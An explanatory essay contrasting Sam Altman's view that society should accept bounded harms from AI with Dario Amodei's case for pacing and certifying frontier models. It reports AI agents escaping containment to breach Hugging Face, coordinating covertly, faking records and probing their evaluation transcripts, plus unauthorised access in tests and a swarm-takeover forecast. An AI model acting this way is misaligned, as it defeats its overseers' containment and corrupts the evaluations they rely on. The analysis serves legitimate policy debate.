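# Sam Altman's remark that the world should accept some bad things from AI

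## What Altman said to Politico and what had happened before it

On 4 October 2026 Politico published an interview with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Brendan Bordelon, a senior technology reporter, asked how Altman's view of the rules for artificial intelligence differed from that of Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic. Altman replied that the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits and for people's freedom to decide what to do with it. He added that he does not accept catastrophic risks. Over the next two days, headlines featured the "bad things" remark, while his exclusion of catastrophic risks mostly appeared lower in the articles.

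The interview was for the first edition of Decoded, a daily technology newsletter and podcast that Bordelon co-writes. Other outlets covered it immediately, sometimes without having seen all of it. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that The Next Web, which ran the article, had not seen the full interview.

Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with Elon Musk and others. Amodei was a research executive there before leaving to help found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The two companies compete for the same customers, and each trains some of the world's most capable AI systems. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recounts that both chief executives signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global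 concern.

So both men treat the danger as real. They differed publicly over regulation, which Anthropic had long campaigned for and OpenAI wanted less of. By October, Sunil (2026) writes in *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'*, the two positions appeared to have moved closer after Altman backed a call by Amodei to slow AI development. Bordelon was in effect asking what the two men still disagreed about.

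A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A chatbot that flatters its users when its developers want it to be frank is misaligned but not out of control, because the developers can still retrain it or switch it off. The graver worry is a misaligned system capable enough to get round such corrections. Sunil quotes Altman as saying "I believe no lab has solved alignment", and reports that he is nervous about rumours that some people think they have solved it well enough to carry on training.

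### The answers

Altman first said there is "a lot of daylight" between the companies, meaning a wide gap. In the remark that made the news, he then said OpenAI believes, in the wording Sunil gives, that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for what the technology brings, and also for "people having the agency". Several headlines dropped the clumsy phrase about agency, but it matters because it adds a second reason to accept the harm, which is that ordinary people would have the power to decide for themselves how to use AI. That reason could matter even to someone who doubts that AI will bring benefits such as new medicines.

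He connected this to regulation. OpenAI favours what Altman calls a lighter touch, meaning rules that leave society to deal with more of the harm after a model's release. Under such rules, he said, "some bad things are going to happen as society figures out the resilience". Resilience here means society's ability to absorb, repair and learn from harm caused with AI. By "figures out", Altman concedes that this ability is incomplete and that some people will be harmed before the defences are ready.

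Altman next said that he would not trade broad access to AI for a guarantee of no major hacks, no misuse and no scams. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the fullest account of this part of his remarks. Altman said that nobody could prevent every bad use of AI, and that the alternative could be to restrict access severely, which he would find unacceptable. His reason was that he expects people to do "orders of magnitude, more good stuff than bad stuff". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the phrase literally means at least a hundred times as much good as harm. None of the outlets reports a calculation behind it, so it is probably best read as a strong expression of confidence.

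The bargain is easy to refuse when put that way, because no regulator in any industry can promise zero scams. The harder choice is how much harm to accept in return for how much access. In the reported remarks, Altman did not say how many hacks would be too many, or how much restriction he would accept to prevent a given number of them.

Altman also rejected the idea of keeping AI safe by leaving it to a single lab. He said he understood why some people think AI is so powerful and so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco should have it", prevent anything bad from happening and decide how to "dole out the benefits". But he called this arrangement a "completely unacceptable trade-off", according to Wheatley (2026) in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman argued that restricting access too far in the name of safety is itself a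 way for things to go "horribly wrong", because people would be "shut out" of the benefits of AI and of a say over their own future.

Altman had expressed this thought before. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* covers an August conversation with the podcaster David Senra, in which Altman worried that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. He also worried that AI would escape human control, and he thought fear of this might lead society to hand control to the few.

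In the last part of his answer, Altman limited the risks he would accept. "Accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand in exchange for the benefits", he said in Quiroz-Gutierrez's transcription, and he named liberty and agency along with the benefits. A bounded risk, in his usage, is one that people understand and whose worst outcome has a limit. Understanding is the stricter requirement, because a risk that has done little damage so far would still fail his test if nobody could say how bad it might get. He would not accept "the really catastrophic risk", and several outlets give "a serious loss of control to AI" as the example. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of harm on a scale from which society could not readily recover, though each company sets its own threshold.

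Wheatley reads the remarks as a programme for regulators, who would identify the catastrophic risks, act firmly against those, and leave people free to experiment with the rest. Wheatley also reports that Altman agrees with Amodei on the need for regulation, supporting tough rules in some areas but objecting to strict regulation elsewhere. This position is much milder than the headlines, but it is also less definite than it sounds, because it depends on regulators being able to tell in advance which risks are catastrophic.

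### Whether he was describing Anthropic

The outlets' quotations differ by a few words, mostly without affecting the meaning. Forster (2026), in *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, prints "acceptance" where Sunil prints "accepting", and Quiroz-Gutierrez keeps the spoken "likes" that others removed. But most reports begin the main quotation at "We believe", which makes it look like a direct contrast with Anthropic, since Bordelon had asked about Amodei. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026) includes the words that came before, "One of the differences between us and some of the stricter AI safety people". Altman had been asked about one competitor but answered about a looser group, and he did not say who was in it.

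It is also unclear whether Altman's remark about a single lab in San Francisco refers to Anthropic. Wheatley prints the remark right after "a lot of daylight" and adds "[between us]", so readers will naturally take it as a description of Anthropic. Stanciuc attributes the view only to "some people". In Kanchwala's *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'*, Altman is responding to technology advisers close to President Donald Trump who have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, the idea that safety rules would entrench the big companies already in the market. That context makes Anthropic the more likely target. But in the quoted words Altman names nobody and attributes the view he rejects to "people who are like". OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so the location doesn't identify the lab either.

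The claim that Altman was attributing the single-lab view to Anthropic is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. That view would be wrong as a description of what Anthropic has asked for in public. Amodei has proposed binding tests for frontier models, modelled on aviation safety, and such a rule would apply to every company that builds those models, including Anthropic. Several companies could pass the tests and sell their products, as several manufacturers sell airliners. One can still argue that expensive tests favour rich companies, which is the regulatory-capture charge, but a market with a few large firms is quite different from a single laboratory handing out the benefits.

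According to Stanciuc, an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico in response that the company's proposed rules cover only frontier models. If so, they would not apply to a small firm building on an older or weaker model, or to much of the everyday misuse that Altman listed, because a scammer does not need the most capable model. This somewhat weakens the suggestion that stricter safety rules would shut the public out of AI in general. It does less to answer Altman's worry about the newest systems, because the rules would cover those, and a person who cares about broad access to AI presumably cares about access to the best of it.

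Besides Anthropic, Altman and Bordelon discussed a safety accord that technology executives had just signed at the White House, and Trump's order to rename AI "superintelligence". Altman also called Musk a bully, though TechSpot reports that Altman would still work with him.

### July to 5 October 2026

Altman spoke after a summer in which OpenAI's models had broken into other organisations' computer systems more than once. Three weeks earlier, he had publicly sided with Amodei on slowing down. If an entry begins with "by", its date is that of a news report, and the event may have happened a little earlier.

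- 16 July: Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems.
- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) stated that its own models had caused the breach during an internal test.
- 29 July: Altman met members of Congress and told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026).
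- By 18 August: OpenAI said that it had paused AI training for two weeks after the breach.
- By 25 August: OpenAI backed a California law that obliges AI companies to report any loss of control of a model, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.
- 3 September: Axios published an interview with Altman, Allen's *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), as leading figures in AI warned of more ominous behaviour from AI systems within weeks or months.
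- By 10 September: An Anthropic researcher resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".
- 12 September: Fortune published an interview in which Altman hinted at a safety pact among AI companies, Oreskovic's *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (2026).
- By 13 September: Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and Altman backed the call the same day.
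- Also in September: Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests.
- 29 September: Technology executives, among them Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed to a voluntary safety accord at the White House.
- The same week: OpenAI announced a pause in developing frontier models after its next one showed signs of dangerous behaviour, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*.
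- The same week: Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails that a third party had approved, Sunil reports.
- 4 October: Politico published the interview.
- 5 October: Decoded launched, and OpenAI was one of four AI companies due to testify under oath on AI safety before the New York City Council.

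## Altman's case for accepting some harm

Altman gave Politico conclusions more than reasons. Most of the reasons are in essays and interviews that he and OpenAI had produced since 2023, and together they make an argument that runs, in its strongest form, as follows:

1. Nobody can make a general-purpose tool free of misuse without severely restricting it.
2. People who have the tool will do far more good with it than bad.
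3. Shutting people out is itself a serious harm, because it costs them power and agency.
4. Society adapts to limited harms as it meets them.
5. Catastrophic risks fall outside the bargain.

If these claims are right, society should let people use AI widely and accept the limited harms that follow, while refusing the catastrophic risks. Altman made nearly all of them in the remarks that Quiroz-Gutierrez transcribed. He mentioned adaptation only in the phrase about society figuring out "the resilience", and OpenAI's earlier writing explains what he meant by it.

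### Which premises carry the conclusion

The claim about misuse is the easiest to accept. A model that can write to a bank's customers for the bank can also write them a phishing email, which imitates the bank to steal their passwords, and the two requests may look identical. A filter strict enough to stop every such email would also stop the bank's own. But this shows only that wide access allows some harm. That harm might be large or small, and some precautions might reduce it with little downside.

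Altman's case depends mostly on how far the good outweighs the bad. Taken literally, his "orders of magnitude" could mean that wide access yields 100 units of good for each unit of harm. A restriction that prevented all of the harm but also 2% of the good would then not be worthwhile, since society would lose two units of good to avoid one unit of harm. But if a restriction prevented half of the harm and only 0.2% of the good, society would lose just 0.2 units of good to avoid 0.5 units of harm, which would be worthwhile. So the ratio, even if correct, is an argument only against blunt restrictions. An identity check for people who want help finding flaws in software could be worthwhile or not, depending on how many honest users it puts off.

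That sum already includes part of the harm of exclusion. Someone who cannot use AI to make sense of a medical bill has lost a benefit, and counting that loss twice would overstate the case for access. But exclusion also deprives people of power, meaning a say in what the technology does and who gains from it. If that loss is serious in its own right, Altman could defend wide access even with a much less favorable ratio of benefits to harms.

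Adaptation matters because each new model makes scammers and hackers more capable along with everybody else, so a balance that is favourable this year could be unfavourable two models later. The bargain Altman proposes will not stay worthwhile for long unless defences improve as well.

Altman can weigh AI's benefits against its harms only because he leaves out catastrophes. No number of explained medical bills makes up for an event from which society cannot recover, so if he counted such events, even a small chance of one could outweigh the benefits. But without them, his argument covers only harms that people can recognise in advance as limited.

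All five premises also concern who may use a finished model. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased, according to Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, so no restriction on customers would have prevented the breach, and no customer had gained any agency in return for it. OpenAI could fairly reply that risky tests are a necessary part of making models that the public will later use. But that is an argument for building the models, and it needs reasons beyond the ones Altman gave Politico for sharing them.

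### Why Altman counts exclusion as a harm

OpenAI had been making this claim for at least a year. In August 2025 its head of policy proposed treating access to AI as a right. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025) argued that railways, electricity and the internet had brought great progress but also deep inequality, and that people had considered these technologies' social effects only long after adopting them.

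Altman's own version is more about power. In *Our principles*, which OpenAI published in April, Altman (2026) described two possible futures. In one, a few companies control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the other, which he thought much better, power is decentralised and held by people. Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that is generally smarter than humans). They added that societies are fragile when power is concentrated and resilient when it is widely shared. On this view, excluding people wrongs them and also makes everyone else less safe.

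However, using AI is different from controlling it. A person with a ChatGPT account can use a very capable model, but OpenAI keeps the model on computers it controls, sets the rules and can change or withdraw the service. This access spreads the benefits of AI much more widely than power over it. If billions of people used AI but three companies ran it, that would still be a version of the future Altman warns against. He partly recognised this in April, when he wrote that democratic processes, and not just AI labs, should settle the key decisions. Releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would give users much more control, but the developer could never withdraw the model.

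OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the claim about exclusion. *Pacing our model development*, an August 2026 issue of its policy newsletter, described a "flywheel" in which broad access creates scale, scale creates new lines of business, and the money pays for computing power that makes better models available to more people. OpenAI therefore earns more when access expands, though this does not make the claim false.

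In practice Altman accepts some limits on access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the public would soon get Astra, the company's next model, but that a small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities first. This is staged access, which means giving a powerful model or capability to vetted users before, or instead of, the general public. OpenAI admitted that the extra safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. By Altman's reasoning those people suffer a real loss, but he evidently thinks it is justified. He therefore weighs the harm of excluding people against other harms, and he disagrees with stricter safety advocates partly about how much it should count.

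### How resilience is supposed to work

At a town hall in January 2026, Altman said that AI security should move "from one of blocking to one of resilience", according to SecurityBrief UK. He argued that companies cannot keep blocking access and filtering harmful prompts indefinitely as powerful models spread. A filter on one company's model does little good once criminals can get the same help from a model without one.

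In a hypothetical hacking case, a company releases a model that is better than its predecessors at finding security flaws. A criminal uses it to find a flaw in a program that many hospitals run, and steals patient records from one of them. Detection happens when the hospital's staff notice odd traffic on their network, or when the AI company spots the pattern in the criminal's account. For repair, the company closes the account, the program's developers issue a patch, and the hospital installs it. The last step, adaptation, separates resilience from merely putting up with crime. The developers begin checking their own code with the same kind of model before they ship it, and hospitals begin to insist on this when they buy software, so the next criminal finds fewer flaws.

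Altman's case relies on defenders being able to use the same ability that made the attack possible. He wrote in April that as models improve at cybersecurity, "we" must rapidly use them to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, and train them to help everyone write safer programs. People disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

Some defences have to exist before the harm does. Altman's example is an engineered disease. He wants countermeasures that work against any pathogen, because nobody can know beforehand which one an attacker would make. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave more detail in *Resilience in the age of AI*, which he wrote in 2026 for the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm. He proposed protective equipment, indoor air cleaning, medical countermeasures and earlier detection of outbreaks. The Foundation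 was then finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and expected to spend a combined $25 billion on resilience and curing disease over the coming years.

The cycle can break at any step. Some harms can't be detected at a single moment. Zaremba says the Foundation is concerned about AI's effects on young people's learning and relationships, and he calls for better evidence because nobody yet knows what those effects are. Repair costs money, and Zaremba expects organisations with fewer resources to find it much harder to put up AI-ready defences as fast as they need them.

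Adaptation can also be too slow. OpenAI released the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability in February 2026. By 1 September it had rated Astra "Critical", which means that with the right tools Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A hospital that began replacing its old software in February would probably still have been replacing it in September.

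### Gradual deployment from GPT-2 to Astra

In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive writing in bulk. Altman wrote in April 2026 that the worry was misplaced in retrospect, but that it led OpenAI to adopt "iterative deployment". Under this approach, the company releases a system, watches what people do with it, and uses what it learns to make the next one safer.

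Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects to this history. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports his argument that OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment when it released GPT-2 in stages. Whether that caution was a mistake or was sensible given what people knew in 2019 affects whether it is a reason to release sooner next time or an example to follow. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage thought OpenAI's retelling subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. On paper, Altman's principles of April 2026 put the burden of proof the other way, committing OpenAI to caution under uncertainty and to relaxing constraints as evidence comes in.

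Altman made the general case in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT appeared. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are fairly low. Releasing weaker systems first would also reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations, in which the first mistake is final. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* restated the point by saying that people can prepare better when they have concrete AIs to think about. Altman also wrote that more use of AI would generally lead to good, and that society should agree on "extremely wide bounds" within which individual users have a lot of discretion. In October 2026 he offered much the same bargain, with catastrophe as the outer bound.

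One assumption behind this case is that AI progress is continuous, which OpenAI spelled out in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once pictured AGI arriving in a single jump, from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world, but now described a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, today's model resembles tomorrow's, and a developer can learn from one how to make the next safe. OpenAI therefore claims that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If progress jumps, the lessons may not transfer, and OpenAI concedes in the same document that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also wrote there that some disruption from AI may be unavoidable, and that societies would have to find democratic ways of deciding about the trade-offs. That is close to accepting "some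 bad things", though Altman's remarks to Politico, as reported, don't mention deciding democratically.

In his April 2026 principles, Altman described resilience as an expansion of iterative deployment. In 2023 he already wanted society to adjust as OpenAI released its models. Now he also wanted governments, other companies and whole industries to build defences, since "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". He wrote that he could imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to trade some empowerment of users for more resilience. If sharing power widely makes a society resilient, as he and Pachocki wrote in June, it is odd that becoming more resilient could require giving people less of it. Both can be true of different capabilities, such as a chatbot and a hacking tool, but then the general statement that access makes society safer needs an exception for the capabilities that people worry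 about most.

Such a period soon came after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI slowed parts of its frontier research and held back a large reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until 28 August. Altman told TIME that month, according to ThePrint, that "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". Losing momentum mattered because OpenAI trailed Anthropic in revenue. ThePrint puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion and OpenAI's at roughly $40 billion.

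On 2 September he told Allen that he expected OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Pacing means deliberately slowing capability improvements so that safety work can keep up. In the same interview he said that "It has all gone quite well so far", and also that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". These two remarks are hard to reconcile, because a good record with earlier models is reassuring about the next one only if it is much like them, and Altman's description of "unknown waters" implies that it is not.

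A week later, OpenAI's policy chief said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements tied to what a model can do. By mid-September, Altman was saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to the summary in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

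Altman's aims changed little between 2023 and October 2026. At both dates he wanted broad access to AI, expected its use to do more good than harm, and treated the gravest risks as a separate matter. OpenAI's conduct changed more. By the autumn of 2026 it was delaying models, reserving the riskiest abilities for vetted users and asking for federal law. Altman had allowed for this in 2023, when he wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, in which case OpenAI would significantly change its plans, and that AI developers would probably need to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments. The summer's decisions look more like a use of that exception than a change of mind. But the evidence that prompted them came from a failed containment inside OpenAI, whereas the case for gradual deployment had been that society would learn from products already in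 use.

### Cars, electricity and the early internet

Altman and Pachocki explain resilience by comparing AI with the car, which they say became broadly beneficial only because societies introduced seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences, crash tests and roads. None of these was meant to stop people driving. Zaremba makes a similar comparison with electricity. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station lit up Manhattan in 1882, and badly protected wiring later electrocuted workers and bystanders in cities across the country. Some cities debated giving up electricity, but people instead developed insulated wires, circuit breakers, a national electrical code and independent testing laboratories.

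This history does support Altman's argument. Nobody in 1900 could have written good safety rules for the cars of 1960, because it took many crashes to learn what kills people in them. A government that had insisted on no deaths before allowing any driving would have had no cars. Zaremba points out that each layer of protection made electricity more accessible as well as safer. The early internet was similar. Its designers largely assumed that users could trust one another, and spam filters, routine encryption and automatic security updates came after people had suffered without them.

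Restrictions did much to make cars safe, though. People must pass a test to get a driving licence, and manufacturers crash-test new models before selling them. The law also forced some safety measures on the industry. The United States first required seat belts in new cars in 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T, which shows how long a society can take to act on a harm it has got used to. The comparison therefore supports compulsory rules and testing before release at least as well as it supports lighter regulation.

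AI may not allow that much time. Zaremba calls speed the one critical difference between AI and earlier technologies, because people took millennia to build resilience to fire and decades to build it to electricity, while AI is changing within years. He concludes that people must build defences alongside the technology. That is sensible, but it removes the most reassuring part of the comparison, which was that societies could still build their defences after the harm came.

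Cars also do their damage in small, separate events. A crash may be terrible for the people in it, but the rest of the traffic keeps moving, and engineers can study thousands of crashes to find what they have in common. Fire was worse. It burned down whole cities before there were hydrants and building codes, but the survivors could rebuild. A pathogen that someone designed with AI's help might spread around the world before anyone understood what it was, and there might be no second case to learn from. Altman would say he refuses to accept this sort of risk.

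However, his exception does not cover every irreparable harm. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies for lack of treatment, the harm is limited by any standard a regulator could write, so it falls within what he thinks the world should accept. The hospital can restore its systems and the software's developers can fix the vulnerability, which will make later patients safer but will not help the patient who died.

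## Anthropic's case for slower development and binding rules

Dario Amodei hopes for at least as much from AI as Altman does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on his website on 12 September, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, speed up economic growth and bring about a renaissance of democracy. He asks for slower development even though he knows from experience that delay can lead to deaths. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that was untreatable fifty years ago.

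Amodei thinks that leaving AI unbuilt would deny people these benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's founding idea was that a company could build AI carefully, succeed commercially and so push its rivals to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". Amodei (2026) gives an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

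In the same follow-up, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how developers train and test their models and how governments oversee them. Altman treats some harm as unavoidable and argues that AI is worth it, whereas Amodei thinks developers can reduce the harm if they take more time.

### Why capability should improve more slowly

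When a model misbehaves, its developer has to notice, work out why, change the training and check that the change worked. If capabilities improve faster than people can do this, each new model arrives before anyone has applied the lessons of the last one. Anthropic used to respond by investing more in safety. By September, Amodei had decided this was no longer enough and that capability gains must slow so that risk prevention could keep up.

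One of two things that had changed Amodei's mind was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. He wrote that this had made AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer. AI can speed up safety research too, but people still have to understand the results before they can rely on them.

The other was the breach of Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had been testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) summarises the investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart discovered a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the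 attack. Some risked their own test scores to run experiments that might help the group.

Amodei's forecast assumes a swarm as misaligned as that one but more capable. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period begins in March 2027, so it is too early to check the forecast. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) cites experts who said such a takeover might not be feasible.

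OpenAI had also reduced the agents' safeguards to find the limits of what the agents could do, so the breach is weaker evidence about products with their safeguards on than about whether a developer can contain its own tests, for which it is good evidence. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

A swarm that disabled the computers of a few hundred hospitals would be enough to support his case for slowing down, even if it didn't take down the whole internet. The timing matters more than the scale, because legislators have time to deal with such a swarm in the ordinary way if it is five years away, but almost certainly don't if it is six months away.

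### What the extra time is for

Amodei did not support a pause when campaigners called for one in 2023, because he could not see what anyone would do with the time. Models then could hardly deceive people or attack computers, and he wrote that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use AI.

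Altman's gradual deployment also relies on learning from today's systems. He expects much of that learning to come from public use, while Amodei expects it to come from research on models before their successors arrive. Both plans will fall short if today's models turn out to be too simple for lessons from them to apply to the models of 2028.

Pacing, as he defines it, does not mean that companies stop training models. They would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

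1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access like that of an employee. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need governments' help, since rivals that agree to hold back their products may break competition law.
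3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

The evaluators come first because a slowdown that nobody can check would probably not last. Each company would suspect the others of training in secret and have a reason to do the same. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. According to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company had already endorsed a petition by employees of AI companies on pacing frontier development, which Amodei signed.

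### If China does not slow down

In a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and discusses, Amodei limits his proposed slowdown to the lead that American companies have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slow down by more than that, he argues, those projects could pull ahead. He expects the Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if they came through those risks safely, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

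If American companies were eight months ahead of China, they could spend eight extra months on safety before losing their lead. Amodei hopes for a year or two, so the rest would have to come from slowing China's progress or from an agreement with Beijing. He wants to try both. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists the measures he favours for keeping the lead, including blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stopping Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, protecting model weights from theft, and cracking down on distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs.

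These measures may get in the way of the agreement. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. That threat works only if the United States would lift the pressure in return. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", so he seems to have little to offer Beijing beyond a lower risk of disaster. That might still be enough, because a botnet that took over the internet would also take over China's networks.

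Critics attack the China argument from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to slowing down at all. That is unfair, because the plan would slow development only while the American lead lasts, though nobody can measure the lead exactly, and an error of a few months could use it all up. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what it means to lead when one country may have the best model and the other more robots and factories. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time and provoke it to move against Taiwan. He is less convincing when he accuses Amodei of assuming that AI will obey the Chinese government while warning elsewhere that it may obey nobody. Amodei considers both possibilities in the passage Bauschard quotes.

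### A regulator like the one for aircraft

Amodei had set out most of his legal proposals in June 2026, before the summer's breaches. Until then Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, which require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that stricter laws might have aimed at the wrong dangers, a problem he had seen in Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, a company could easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that hardly matter, then find that some of the biggest risks were never on the list.

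That is a strong argument for Altman's lighter touch, but Amodei now thinks it is out of date. His view changed after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how serious a risk frontier models pose to cybersecurity. He compares AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, which the modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He bases his proposal for new rules on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines in the United States may fly it.

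The rules would cover only models above a certain threshold of computing power, which Amodei's essay does not specify. A qualified third party would test each of these models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government would review the results and could block a model if it found an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. It could not use this power for any other purpose, and the law would need protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to guard their model weights and report safety incidents promptly.

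Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a release as well. The FAA did something similar in 2019 when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, two years after certifying it, because two of the aircraft had crashed. An AI company could withdraw a model within hours if it ran the model on its own computers, but not if it had released the weights.

The comparison with aircraft is weakest on testing. Engineers know fairly well which loads a wing must bear, and an aircraft can't alter the instruments that measure it. Franzen reports that the agents in OpenAI's test looked into manipulating the transcripts of their own evaluation and faked some records of what they had done. If a model can do that, a good test result is less reliable.

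The Hugging Face breach came mainly from an unreleased model, so a power to block releases would not have prevented it. Under Amodei's proposals of 30 November, according to Stanton, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and the government could block either activity as well as a commercial release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Amodei also asked for a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Another principle is to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

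Outside this area he often wants less regulation. A new medicine typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval system, and he worries that AI will produce more good candidates than regulators can handle. He suggests they prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. For the uses of AI, as opposed to AI itself, he worries more that regulation will slow progress than that it will miss important risks.

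### How well Altman's description fits

Like the aviation-style tests, the pacing plan would not give AI to one laboratory, since it needs several companies to agree. Amodei has also argued directly against leaving a company in charge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January he called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres and could influence many millions of users. In June he wrote that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and that both needed checks on their power.

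He also made some of Altman's points about agency. He proposed that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government is using against them. He thought it was valuable for the whole world to experiment with AI in as many new ways as possible, because that is how people will discover new kinds of work.

Altman's worry about people being "shut out" applies more strongly to Amodei's foreign policy. Amodei wants democracies to share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries until joining their coalition becomes more attractive than staying outside. People in the excluded countries would have less access to AI because of their governments' actions, and many of them never chose those governments.

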